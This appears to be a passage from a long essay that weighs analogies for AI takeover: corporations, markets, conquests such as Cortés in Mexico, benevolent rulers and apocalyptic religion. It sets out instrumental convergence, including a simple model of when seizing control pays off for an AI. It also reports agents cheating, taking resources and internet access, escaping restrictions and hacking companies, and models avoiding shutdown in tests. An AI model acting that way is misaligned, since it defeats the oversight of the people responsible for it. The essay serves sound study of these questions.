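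Adding employees helps little with tasks like Go, as a simple model shows. Suppose each employee proposes one plan, and the quality of the plans follows a bell curve. The chance that a plan is at least z standard deviations above the average falls roughly as e^(−z²/2), so finding one that good takes about e^(z²/2) employees. The best of n plans is therefore about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average. The exact expected values are about 2.5 for a hundred employees, 3.2 for a thousand and 3.9 for ten thousand, so each tenfold increase in staff brings a smaller improvement than the last. Even these gains assume that the employees think independently and that the boss can recognise the best plan.

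Arbital then argues that corporations don't make good use of even the intelligence they have. An outsider can often see a better strategy than the one a company is following. Companies also show little interest in improving how they think. Few have set up internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions like whether a project will finish on time, perhaps because the results would embarrass managers. A company can't redesign its employees' brains, and adding rules to improve its decisions often just creates bureaucracy. It also can't think faster than its employees when each step depends on the one before.

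On goals, Arbital grants that some corporations, such as tobacco companies, have acted like psychopaths towards the outside world, but replies that their directors and employees would object to being turned into paperclips. The example comes from the *paperclip maximiser* thought experiment, in which an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible uses everything on Earth, including people, as raw material. A company that tried this would act against the interests of all its employees and owners.

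Finally, a corporation has to deal with other corporations, governments and the public, which are all at least as clever as it is and just as fast. Many penalties also fall on individuals. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the company might profit, but the employees who arranged it would risk prison.

Arbital considers it a mistake to argue that superintelligence is no more dangerous than corporations just because powerful organisations already exist. It also argues that calling corporations the real danger changes the subject, unless one has already shown that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely.

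### How well the reply holds up

In 2016 a company did beat one of the world's best Go players, when AlphaGo, a program built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, defeated Lee Sedol. This supports Arbital's diagnosis, since human players had been the limit and the company got past it by building a machine. But it also means that "corporation" and "AI" can no longer be compared as separate things. The Kasparov game is weaker evidence because it was a single game, and a crowd of volunteers voting over the internet isn't organised like a company.

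Arbital also assumes that winning power is more like playing Go than designing aircraft, which seems only partly right. Wars depend on strategy, but also on weapons, supplies and manufacturing, which huge numbers of people can work on together. Governments have conquered continents without leaders much cleverer than the best opposing generals. So Arbital shows that corporations aren't superintelligent in the full sense, but not that only a superintelligence could be dangerous. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* explains that Bostrom distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence, and that corporations come closest to the collective kind.

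A bigger problem is that the thought experiment stipulates the paperclip maximiser's motives. Arbital says that the maximiser, unlike a corporation, is "actually motivated to literally kill all opposition". Whether real AI systems would have such motives is the question in dispute, and Grace's Walmart example was a reason to doubt it. The Arbital reply shows that a corporation is very different from a paperclip maximiser, but not which of the two a future AI would resemble.

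Some of the differences Arbital lists also depend on very fast self-improvement. One is that a project two months ahead of its nearest rival could turn that lead into an overwhelming one. Another is that an AI could quickly make up for starting with no factories, money or army, for example by designing its own biological organisms. If AI improves gradually, rivals and governments have time to respond, and the outside checks that work on corporations might work on AI for years.

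Other differences would remain even if no AI ever improved itself. Software can run faster than a brain. Its operators can copy it, and the copies might cooperate much better than employees do. A commenter on the forum version of Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* argued that large corporate conspiracies tend to leak, whereas AI would have no such trouble coordinating with itself. That is too confident, since copies given different tasks could come into conflict, but a company of humans does have more potential whistleblowers.

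Of the differences that don't depend on fast self-improvement, the most important is that an AI has no human members. Every state and corporation so far has needed people to carry out its orders, and those people can refuse, stall, resign or talk to a journalist. Kuipers imagined a corporation, perhaps in finance, with no human workers or even shareholders. It would have the legal rights and money of a corporation without this restraint. Software good enough to do the jobs would make this possible, even without superintelligence.

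### Does the case for AI risk prove too much?

Grace turned the comparison into a test of the risk argument itself. If an argument also "proves" something false, there must be a mistake in it somewhere. Grace therefore took the case for AI risk and replaced "AI" with "corporations":

1. Corporations are likely to pursue goals, because goal-directed behaviour is profitable.
2. Their goals will probably be about as bad for humanity as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to write down everything people value, and a goal like maximising revenue can work well for a time before the company becomes powerful enough to pursue it in openly harmful ways.
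3. Corporations are far more capable than individuals, so they will either destroy humanity quickly or gradually collect the power and resources to control the future.

A few parts of the original argument, such as the details of machine learning, don't apply to corporations, but Grace doesn't think they are essential. The adapted argument describes some real problems with corporations. Yet few people think corporations are about to end the human race, and so far we have kept them more or less under control.

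The obvious answer is that corporations consist of humans, aren't clever enough, or don't pursue their goals consistently enough. Grace anticipates this and replies that the argument for AI risk then has to include these differences. That seems right to me, because "more capable than a person, with different goals" describes Walmart as well as a superintelligence, so an argument based only on that description omits what makes AI special.

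*Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) argues that the comparison with corporations leaves out AI's potential to keep getting more capable. A corporation has no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity as a whole, because it employs a small fraction of the population and its employees want different things and are hard to coordinate. Developers have reasons to keep building more capable AI, which at some point could overpower everyone. This answers Grace's objection, but the conclusion then depends on a forecast about AI that facts about corporations cannot confirm.

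One can also deny that the record is reassuring. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* points out that governments have stockpiled nuclear weapons and apparently come close to using them several times. Some have seized enormous power over their own people and caused disasters with it. The author concedes that no government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever, and isn't sure whether the record as a whole supports or undermines the risk argument.

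I think the best argument against taking comfort from corporations comes from the same post. Governments would never allow a company to keep its own nuclear arsenal, and they may hold back any company that threatens to become a rival. If so, corporations look safe partly because governments restrain them. A superintelligence more powerful than every government would have no such restraint, so Walmart's good behaviour would be poor evidence of how it would act.

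### Systems that want nothing

Runciman and Kuipers treat states and corporations as agents. The statistician Cosma Shalizi and the political scientist Henry Farrell prefer to compare AI with systems that have no aims. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), Shalizi argued that the Singularity has already happened and that we call it the industrial revolution. It created markets and bureaucracies, "vast, inhuman distributed systems" that calculate without pause and tend to expand. He called this tendency a "drive" for want of a better word, because "purpose" would sound too human.

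Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, applied the idea to large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The title refers to an internet joke that depicts such a model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, behind a human mask. Farrell argues that markets, bureaucracies and even democracies are shoggoths too, since each condenses more knowledge than anyone could hold. For example, a company that makes car batteries needs to know the price of lithium, but not how it is mined. A language model condenses the knowledge in text in a similar way. On this view, it won't rebel against its makers "any more (or any less)" than a market will.

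*AI as Social Technology*, published by Farrell and Shalizi through the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, develops this position and calls it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They focus more on what such systems leave out. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Much of the harm came from officials acting on a false summary, which illustrates how a catastrophe can occur without anyone planning it.

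Farrell and Shalizi also challenge the hope, held by some advisers to the Trump administration, that AI will replace disobedient officials with software that does exactly what the leader orders. They doubt this would work, because officials at every level have to balance aims that nobody can measure on a single scale. If it did work, it would remove the people whose reluctance has limited what states can do.

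The category error is harder to establish than the paper suggests. It observes that language models are not optimisers, although an optimiser adjusts them during training. But as the paper also discusses, companies and governments now deploy these models as agents that carry out open-ended tasks. By the textbook definition that Kuipers used, a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them is an agent, whatever the model inside it was first trained to do. Whether such agents will develop lasting goals of their own depends on their training and design, and cannot be inferred from the history of markets.

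An earlier Singularity also does not rule out another. Farrell concludes from the industrial revolution that we can stop fantasising about a future Singularity and study the systems we have. Runciman calls much the same history the First Singularity, and devotes the end of *The Handover* to the possibility of a second.

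## Conquerors, usurpers and rulers as models of AI takeover

Runciman, Farrell and Shalizi compare AI with institutions that grew slowly and without a plan. People who worry about an AI takeover often imagine something faster and more personal, and they take their terms from the history of conquests, coups and kings.

### What the political words assume

"Takeover" implies that somebody holds power now and somebody else will seize it, usually without any right to it. "Coup" adds that the usurper is an insider, such as a general or a minister, who captures a state in working order. "Disempowerment" refers only to people losing power, which could happen without anyone seizing it, for example if the world became too complex for them to understand or steer.

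In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales distinguishes two meanings of power. *Power over* people is the ability to make them do things they otherwise wouldn't, while *power to* is the ability to do many things oneself, such as feeding a family or building a dam. In Bales's terms, people would suffer *domination* if AI had illegitimate power over them, *incapacitation* if they could no longer build good lives for themselves, and *disenfranchisement* if humanity lost its influence over the direction of civilisation.

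People could suffer one of these losses without the others. Bales imagines humans keeping most of the Earth while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build their own civilisation. Everyone on Earth might live well and take orders from nobody, yet humanity would have no say in most of what happened in the galaxy.

Comparing AI to a usurper can also obscure the difference between dominating others and having the power to do things. A usurper gains a throne only if the king loses it. Bales accepts that one party's gain is another's loss for domination, but not for power to do things. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do much more, but the patients can do more too. The standard reasons for expecting AI to seek power concern power to do things, so concluding that people will lose out requires a further argument.

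### The projection objection

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has long objected that people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with ambition. He argues that intelligence is skill at achieving goals and doesn't determine what those goals are. Humans try to dominate one another because evolution favoured ancestors who competed for status, mates and food. AI has no such ancestors, so in his view, expecting it to behave like a conquistador projects human psychology onto it. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, accepts that AI poses real dangers but thinks that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. The dispute continues in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), which introduces an interview with Pinker by asking whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power.

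The objection works well against the Terminator, and psychologists have found that people readily attribute human motives to things they don't understand. But people can make this mistake and still be right about the danger, if an AI would seek power for some other reason.

Pinker also argues that no system is good at every problem and that knowledge of the world comes only from observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies that each generation of models has been more intelligent than the last, and that nobody has a compelling reason to expect progress to stop just before human level. This reply concerns how capable AI could become, but a very capable AI might still have no use for power.

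### Instrumental convergence, premise by premise

The usual answer to Pinker accepts that intelligence and goals are separate things. It relies on instrumental convergence, a thesis that Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed. Bales gives a short version of the argument. With its assumptions written out, it goes like this:

1. Some AI systems will choose actions because those actions promote a goal. Developers may build them this way because it is useful, or training may produce the habit by accident.
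2. Some things help with almost any goal, for example money, computing power and not being switched off.
3. A capable system will recognise these things and know how to get them.
4. More of them usually helps more, so the system will not be satisfied with a little.
5. Nothing else in the system's goals, training or circumstances gives it a strong enough reason to hold back.

A system that satisfies all five will seek a great deal of power without enjoying it. Even without a drive to dominate, an AI that looks for a cure for cancer and one that trades shares would both have a use for money, and both would do worse at their tasks if somebody switched them off.

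The fourth and fifth premises are the easiest to doubt, as a simple model shows. Suppose a system gets an outcome worth *v* if it stays within its limits, *V* if it seizes control, and nothing if it tries and fails. If *q* is the chance of success, trying is worthwhile only when *qV* > *v*, or *q* > *v*/*V*.

Bales gives two examples of goals for a stock-trading system. One is to advise, within the next minute, on whether to make a particular trade. The system can already do this almost as well as it ever could, so *v*/*V* might be 0.99, and seizing control would make sense only if success were nearly certain. The other is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. By that goal, controlling the whole economy might be worth a thousand times more than trading within the system's limits. Then *v*/*V* is 0.001, and even a one in five hundred chance of success would justify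 trying to seize control.

Bales calls these *narrowly scoped* and *broadly scoped* goals, and considers it an open empirical question whether AI will develop broad ones. A system with a broad goal might still hold back if training had given it firm rules about which means are acceptable, or if it were averse to risk. Some philosophers also doubt the first premise, because they think nothing can really pursue a goal unless it cares about something. Bales gives this objection some weight but doubts it is decisive, since a system might be dangerous without caring in that sense.

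Opinions about the premises as a whole differ widely. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) present the view of MIRI, a research institute that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence. They consider it very likely that superintelligence would be goal-oriented and pursue the wrong goals. Bales thinks the arguments for the strongest claims are speculative and guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to prevent it.

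### From gaining power to ruling people

Even an AI that sought vast resources would need a reason to rule people. Bales finds two: to use their labour, and to stop them from switching it off or building a rival.

Both reasons apply only at certain levels of ability. A weak AI couldn't control people, while an extremely strong one might not benefit from their work or be threatened by their anger. Domination is therefore most likely in a "Goldilocks zone" between the two. AI might pass through this zone gradually, or skip it if any system able to control people is already too strong to need them.

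Force may not be an AI's best method either. War damages even the winner, and people attacked by one AI could fight back with the help of other AIs. An AI that wanted human labour might do better to pay for it, as countries often trade for things they could try to seize.

None of this protects people from an AI whose goal is so broad that the AI takes the land and energy they depend on. Calling that "conquest" is misleading, because conquerors usually want subjects, while such an AI would be more like people clearing a forest for farmland, who don't try to rule the animals in it.

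### What current AI systems add

Until recently, nobody could check the thesis against the behaviour of real systems. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes AI agents at OpenAI that worked together to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. It reports that the agents began to escape their restrictions and reached the internet in May 2026, and that some of them hacked other companies in July. Yudkowsky and colleagues campaign against building superintelligence, but The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) also mentions hundreds of rogue OpenAI test agents in July.

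Researchers also stage scenarios in which a model could do better at its task by taking access it wasn't given or by avoiding a shutdown. Some models do this, and how often they do it varies greatly with the model, its training and its instructions.

These results weaken the projection objection. The agents took resources and access that were useful to them, although they had not evolved a desire for power. But the results are much weaker evidence for the fourth premise. An agent that breaks the rules to finish a task may stop once the task is done, and nothing so far shows that such agents aim to control the world.

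Language models, however, learn from text written by humans, who do have the drives that Pinker describes. A model might seek power because power is useful, or because it was trained on many stories about ambitious people and rebellious machines. If the second explanation is right, AI could acquire the human drive to dominate from its training data, and expecting AI to have that drive would not be pure projection.

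### Cortés in Mexico

The conquest of the Aztec Empire is perhaps the most popular historical model of a takeover, since a small force with better technology overthrew a much larger society. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses. The emperor Moctezuma let the Spaniards into the capital, Tenochtitlan, and they took him hostage. In June 1520 the inhabitants drove them out, killing hundreds.

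Cortés already had steel, guns, horses and some local troops when he lost Tenochtitlan. He returned in 1521 with several hundred Spaniards and tens of thousands of indigenous allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. By then smallpox had killed a large part of the city's population, including Moctezuma's successor. Even so, the siege lasted more than two months.

| What Cortés had | What it did for him | Would an AI have it? |
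|---|---|---|
| Steel, guns and horses | Won battles against larger forces | Not at first. It would need people or robots to make and use weapons |
| Local allies | Supplied most of the soldiers, as well as food and porters | Possibly. People might help for money, out of conviction or without knowing it |
| Smallpox | Killed defenders and their leaders | Not by luck, but it might be able to design a pathogen |
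| Interpreters | Explained the language and local rivalries | Yes. It would already know the languages and much of the history |
| A home overseas | Kept Spain and Cuba out of the Aztecs' reach | Partly. It could copy itself, but its data centres stand on human territory |
| Novelty | Left the Aztecs unsure who the Spaniards were | Less so, since people have discussed the danger for years |

An AI would therefore start with some advantages that Cortés lacked, but it would not have an army or an epidemic, two of the things he needed most. It would also depend on electricity that people supply. To follow his example, it would have to recruit human allies, and divisions among people might make that easy. A government losing a war might accept help from an AI it didn't trust, much as Tlaxcala accepted help from Cortés.

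The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs is weakest as an analogy for superintelligence because the Spaniards were no more intelligent than the Aztecs. They had different weapons and diseases, and the Aztecs had enemies nearby. The conquest is good evidence that a large population doesn't guarantee safety, but it can't show how much greater intelligence could achieve without advantages like horses and smallpox.

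### Choosing precedents

People who argue from history often collect many cases of conquest or takeover, such as Pizarro in Peru, the Portuguese in the Indian Ocean, the Normans in England, the East India Company in Bengal and the Bolsheviks in Petrograd. They choose these cases because the smaller or poorer side won.

Many other attempts at conquest failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in a fight between Spaniards in 1520, landed in Florida in 1528 and led about 300 men inland. They had much the same weapons as Cortés's men, but they found no local allies like his Tlaxcalans and ran out of food. Only four are known to have reached Mexico alive. The Mapuche of southern Chile held off Spain for more than two centuries, and Ethiopia defeated an Italian army in 1896.

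One clear success is enough to show that a small force can overthrow a large society, so this selection matters mainly for claims that such an outcome is likely. Supporting those claims would require looking at the failures as well, along with a defensible way of deciding which cases to count.

Some collections also include non-political examples, such as tumours, invasive species and computer worms. With so many sources to choose from, a writer can find a match for almost any fear, and a long list may be no more convincing than its best example. Writers retelling conquests also tend to emphasise the winner's planning and coordination, because an AI might share those qualities, and to give less attention to disease and luck.

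The better precedents may be those in which the losers invited the winner in. In 1644 a rebel army captured Beijing, and the Ming general Wu Sangui opened a pass in the Great Wall to Manchu forces to help him defeat the rebels. They did, and their dynasty then ruled China until 1912. People are building AI and giving it access to their companies, armies and governments because it is useful, so a usurper at court is probably a closer match than a conqueror from overseas like Cortés.

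### The benevolent ruler

The same model has a hopeful version, in which a superhuman ruler governs well. In *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, Inoue applies Aristotle's classification of regimes by how many rule and whether they rule for the common good. Inoue expects a single superintelligence with overwhelming power to be a philosopher king if alignment succeeds and a tyrant if it fails. A few competing systems would probably form an oligarchy. Inoue prefers a network in which many humans and AI systems depend on one another.

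The philosopher king comes from Plato, not Aristotle. A bigger problem with the scheme is that "king" and "tyrant" are little more than new names for an aligned and a misaligned AI, so they don't help anyone predict which one people would get. Political history is more useful for its arguments against kings, including good ones. Subjects may be unable to tell in advance whether a ruler will be good, and they can't easily remove one who turns bad. A human king's rule at least ends when he dies, but an AI might never die.

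In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that many people in San Francisco's AI industry consider rule by a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes, a view critics call *handoverism*. An employee of a large AI lab told Teslo that he didn't prefer this future but saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and that it was still much better than everyone dying. Teslo quotes Scott Alexander saying he would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was aligned, and at what point most of humanity would have agreed to the handover.

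Consent matters in Bales's analysis too. A basketball coach has power over the players but doesn't dominate them, because they agree to the arrangement and it serves their interests. A superintelligence that took control for everyone's good would lack that agreement. Even if people did agree, they would be disenfranchised, since they would no longer have any say in where civilisation went. Whether this counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how much of humanity's potential lies in governing itself, which forecasts about AI can't settle.

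### The dispute of November 2026

Executives began to argue publicly about handover in autumn 2026. In October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard about a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take increasing control of governments and companies. According to The Harvard Crimson, Ball said people share this view because they think this future is inevitable, not because they think it is good, and he urged the audience to reject it. OpenAI published a version of the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were Ball's own.

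*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, Axios, 25 November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and think that in many cases it should. People familiar with internal discussions described this as a consensus among those employees. The article also described an old company slide, revealed in litigation, with the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box".

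Mills collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay he suggested a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps based on human values. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

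Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Elon Musk repeated his old prediction that humans will be "like pet Labradors" to a superintelligence, though he has also backed technology to enhance the human brain.

Castro (2026) reports in Newsweek, in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, that Amodei answered the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared handing control to AI with old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes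 a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He favours much of the second kind, with limits where it threatens severe job losses or lets AI develop its successors without enough supervision.

In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), Amodei also accuses his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", because they repeat slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Axios stood by its story.

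The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. His distinction accounts for some of them, since a medical decision is arguably a task. It fits the 2024 essay less well, because deciding how an economy rewards people is much closer to governing than to driving a car, though Amodei had offered that only as one possible future. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, considers it reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

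Castro points out that the public positions of Amodei and Altman are nevertheless close. Both want humans in charge, and both of their companies are building systems that make more of the decisions. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that most AI leaders know handover is unpopular but have no better plan. Not building superintelligence is the only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad.

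### Who controls the AI

Debating whether AI should rule can distract from the people who would own it. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, retells an animated film in which a superintelligent yogurt solves America's problems and demands supreme power in return. Most viewers think the yogurt represents AI. Carvalho suggests that it could also represent the human elite that emerges from the AI revolution, and asks who will control those who control the AI.

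Carvalho explores an unlikely but catastrophic scenario in which a few AI companies, protected by governments because of their military importance, gain control over much of the world's economy. Throughout history, elites have needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which has helped to support democracy and public education. If AI and robots did the work and the fighting, elites could abandon these arrangements. Carvalho considers the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism the closest precedent. In this version of the conquest analogy, humans with AI conquer everyone else.

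An *AI-enabled coup*, in which a group of humans uses AI to seize power, would be a faster route to a similar result. Bales sets this possibility aside because it differs from AI seizing power for itself. In an ordinary coup, the plotters depend on people who may refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow had the heads of the army and the KGB on their side, but the troops they needed did not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Plotters with enough armed drones and obedient software would need far fewer people to cooperate. They might command the systems openly, or a developer might secretly train the systems to have a hidden loyalty long before anyone made use of it.

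People who fear misaligned AI therefore want it to accept correction from the humans in charge of it, while people who fear coups by those humans want it to refuse some of their orders, as the troops in Moscow did. An AI that always obeyed its owner would remove the danger of misalignment but make the danger of a coup much worse, while an AI free to judge its owner's orders would need values that people could trust. Designers can try to combine the two approaches, for example with an AI that refuses to help in a coup but never resists being switched off. They would still have to decide who may change its instructions, which is partly a constitutional question.

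## The apocalyptic pattern in stories about superintelligence

Comparisons with conquerors and kings are about who would hold power once superintelligence arrived. Many stories about its arrival also describe the end of the world as people know it, and perhaps the start of a better one. Scholars of religion know this pattern from ancient Jewish and Christian writings and call the outlook behind it *apocalypticism*, the belief that the present order will soon end in a catastrophe that reveals or brings in a new one.

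In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) distinguish the strict sense of "apocalypse" from the popular one. Strictly, an apocalypse is a text that records a divine revelation. In popular use, it means the end of the world from any cause, including nuclear war. A film about killer robots is apocalyptic in the popular sense even if it reveals nothing about God or anyone's destiny.

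### Geraci's list

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, uses the name "Apocalyptic AI" for a movement in popular science books that promises salvation through intelligent machines. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, named three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and purified bodies in which people could live there. In later versions he added the divided world that causes the alienation, which gives a list of four:

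1. The world is split in two. Ancient writers set good against evil and heaven against earth, while writers on AI set mind against body and software against hardware.
2. Believers feel alienated, because the wrong side seems to be winning.
3. A transcendent new world will soon replace this one and end the division.
4. People will enter the new world in new bodies.

A break in history comes between the alienation and the new world. The ancient writers expected God to defeat evil soon, according to a plan that nobody could change.

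In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, an excerpt from a later book, Geraci dates the ancient apocalypses from the second century BCE to the first century CE, when Greeks and then Romans ruled Israel. The alienation in them is often political. In 1 Enoch, one of the Jewish apocalypses, the faithful complain, "We hoped to be the head and have become the tail." But Geraci considers apocalyptic believers optimists at heart, since they expect God to put everything right.

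### Moravec and Kurzweil

Geraci's main examples are the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who wrote *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) examines their books and finds every item on the list.

In these books the body alienates people because it learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies after a few decades. Moravec thinks the worst thing about a person's death is the "wanton loss of knowledge and function". The break is the Singularity, and exponential progress in computing takes the place of God's plan. Kurzweil derives it from what he calls the Law of Accelerating Returns, and another writer in the movement, Hugo de Garis, suggests that the laws of physics may make it inevitable.

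After the break, people copy their minds into machines and live as software. They may start out with robot bodies, but Kurzweil says that in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine". Moravec and Kurzweil both think a person's identity lies in a pattern in the brain rather than in a particular body, so future minds could bring back the dead by simulating them closely enough. Machine intelligence then spreads through space. Moravec expects it to leave behind "a subtler world, with less action and even more thought", and Kurzweil expects dumb matter to turn into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence".

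Some of the finer details also match. Moravec imagines a period of comfortable, Eden-like life on Earth before people leave biology behind. Geraci and Robinson compare this with the thousand-year reign of Jesus, which in Christian tradition precedes the final destruction of the Earth and the creation of the New Jerusalem.

Kurzweil makes the comparison easier by describing his work as a "spiritual quest". Other writers Geraci includes fit the pattern less well. Kevin Warwick expects people to add computers to their brains but keep their bodies, and David Levy doesn't say clearly whether people will upload their minds.

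### Three claims in one

Calling superintelligence an apocalyptic idea can mean that stories about AI have the same *form* as apocalypses, that they *descend* from them, or that they have the same *function* for the people who believe them. These claims are easy to confuse, but each could be true without the others. Similarly, birds and bats both have wings although their last common ancestor had none, and penguins inherited wings but don't use them to fly.

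To show that stories about superintelligence share a form with apocalyptic stories, researchers can compare the texts, preferably using a list of features drawn up in advance and including some stories that shouldn't match. It is harder to show that one descends from the other, because that requires a route by which the ideas travelled and some reason to think people wouldn't have had them otherwise. Evidence about function has to come from people, such as whether a belief about AI comforts them when someone dies, holds a group together, or survives when a predicted date passes.

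Geraci makes a strong case that the books by Moravec and Kurzweil follow the form of apocalyptic stories. Whether other stories about superintelligence also follow it depends on how they end.

### Extinction is not an apocalypse

The historian Moynihan warns against conflating extinction, which he says brings only "the ending of sense", with an apocalypse that completes the moral order of the universe. In his 2020 book on the history of the idea of human extinction, he argues that the idea is distinctly modern, and that earlier writers missed this because they stressed what modern fears have in common with old prophecies. To imagine extinction, people had to accept that the universe had no tendency of its own to produce anything they value.

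Older stories of near-total destruction support his point. An apocalypse reveals something and redeems somebody, which extinction does not. In the story of Noah, nearly everyone drowns, but God has a reason for the flood and chooses who will survive it. If an asteroid killed everyone, there would be no reason for it and nobody left to learn anything from it.

Geraci similarly argues that the Hollywood films people call apocalyptic are really *eschatological*, meaning they deal with the end of the world but not with the new one that should follow. By that standard, a story in which superintelligence simply kills everyone isn't apocalyptic either. Testing three versions of the AI story against his list shows the difference.

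| Element | People upload their minds | Aligned AI brings abundance | AI kills everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided world | Yes, mind against body | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Alienation | Yes, from the body | Partly, from disease and scarcity | Not required |
| Break in history | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New world | Yes, largely virtual | Yes, but an improved version of this one | None for people |
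| New bodies | Yes | Optional | None |

The extinction story shares only the break in history with the apocalyptic pattern, and stories about asteroids and nuclear war share that too. Someone who tells the extinction story may well like the present world and want to keep it.

The abundance story falls in between. *Prophetic memory* (Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh, 2026) quotes a 2022 post in which Sam Altman wrote that people could colonise space, cure all human diseases and "build new realities". Curing all diseases would improve this world rather than abolish it. Moynihan sees a closer link to religion in the hope that an aligned superintelligence would settle every question and bring history to a happy close, which he compares with the Christian millennium. He admits that he may have stretched his own ideas in a similar way at the end of his book, where he wrote about the final triumph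 of intellect over nature.

Many people present the hopeful and the fatal story together, as two possible outcomes. Altman did so in effect when he signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An apocalypse also has two outcomes, but only the righteous enter the new world, whereas in the AI story everyone meets the same fate, whatever they deserve. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that everyone would die, "including children who did not choose this and did not do anything wrong".

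The essayist Ruby Thelot finds a much closer match in *The AI Apocalypse* (2026). Thelot sets out a six-step template for *millenarianism*, the expectation of an imminent, total and collective transformation of life on earth: a soiled world, a prophecy, a time of tribulation, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue by some higher power, and utopia. Thelot fits the AI story to all six steps, with AI researchers as the rescuers. But no single group tells the story in this form. The soiled world, here the flawed human body, and the final utopia come from optimists like Kurzweil, while the threat to survival comes from people who think the optimists are about to get everyone killed. Thelot also writes that the cataclysm is inevitable and necessary for paradise, whereas campaigners against superintelligence think people can prevent the cataclysm by not building superintelligence.

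Thelot does find some sorting in the utopian version. If only the rich could afford to upload their minds or leave the planet, the machine would save an elite and abandon everyone else. This is a fair worry about the utopian version, but it doesn't apply to extinction.

Warnings that people can still act on resemble biblical prophecy more than biblical apocalypse. Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall, the inhabitants repent, and God spares the city. Lagerkvist and colleagues note that a prophet's presence was a reason for hope even when the message was doom, because it meant that people might still avert the disaster. Geraci also distinguishes prophetic oracles, such as those in Isaiah, from true apocalypses.

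One kind of story keeps the apocalyptic pattern even though humanity dies out. The Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin believed that intelligence was growing towards a higher stage that would require the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind". Moynihan sees a similar view in some of today's accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible and sometimes seem to welcome the replacement of humans. Unlike people who warn about AI risk, they side with humanity's successor over humans, so they can treat human extinction as a triumph.

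### Where the pattern came from

Geraci also argues that the wish for mind uploading arose from apocalyptic traditions. He grants that nobody could have predicted mind uploading from studying ancient Christianity, but he thinks the connection is clear in hindsight. His main comparison is with Japan. Shinto finds spiritual power in trees, rocks and manufactured objects, and Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their early industrial robots. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that "robots have the Buddha-nature within them". Geraci argues that the Japanese welcomed robots into ordinary life and that popular writers on robots there had no need for an apocalypse.

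The contrast is suggestive, but Japan and the United States differ in much more than religion. For instance, Japan had a large robotics industry and an ageing population that gave it practical reasons to like robots. Two countries are also too few to separate these influences.

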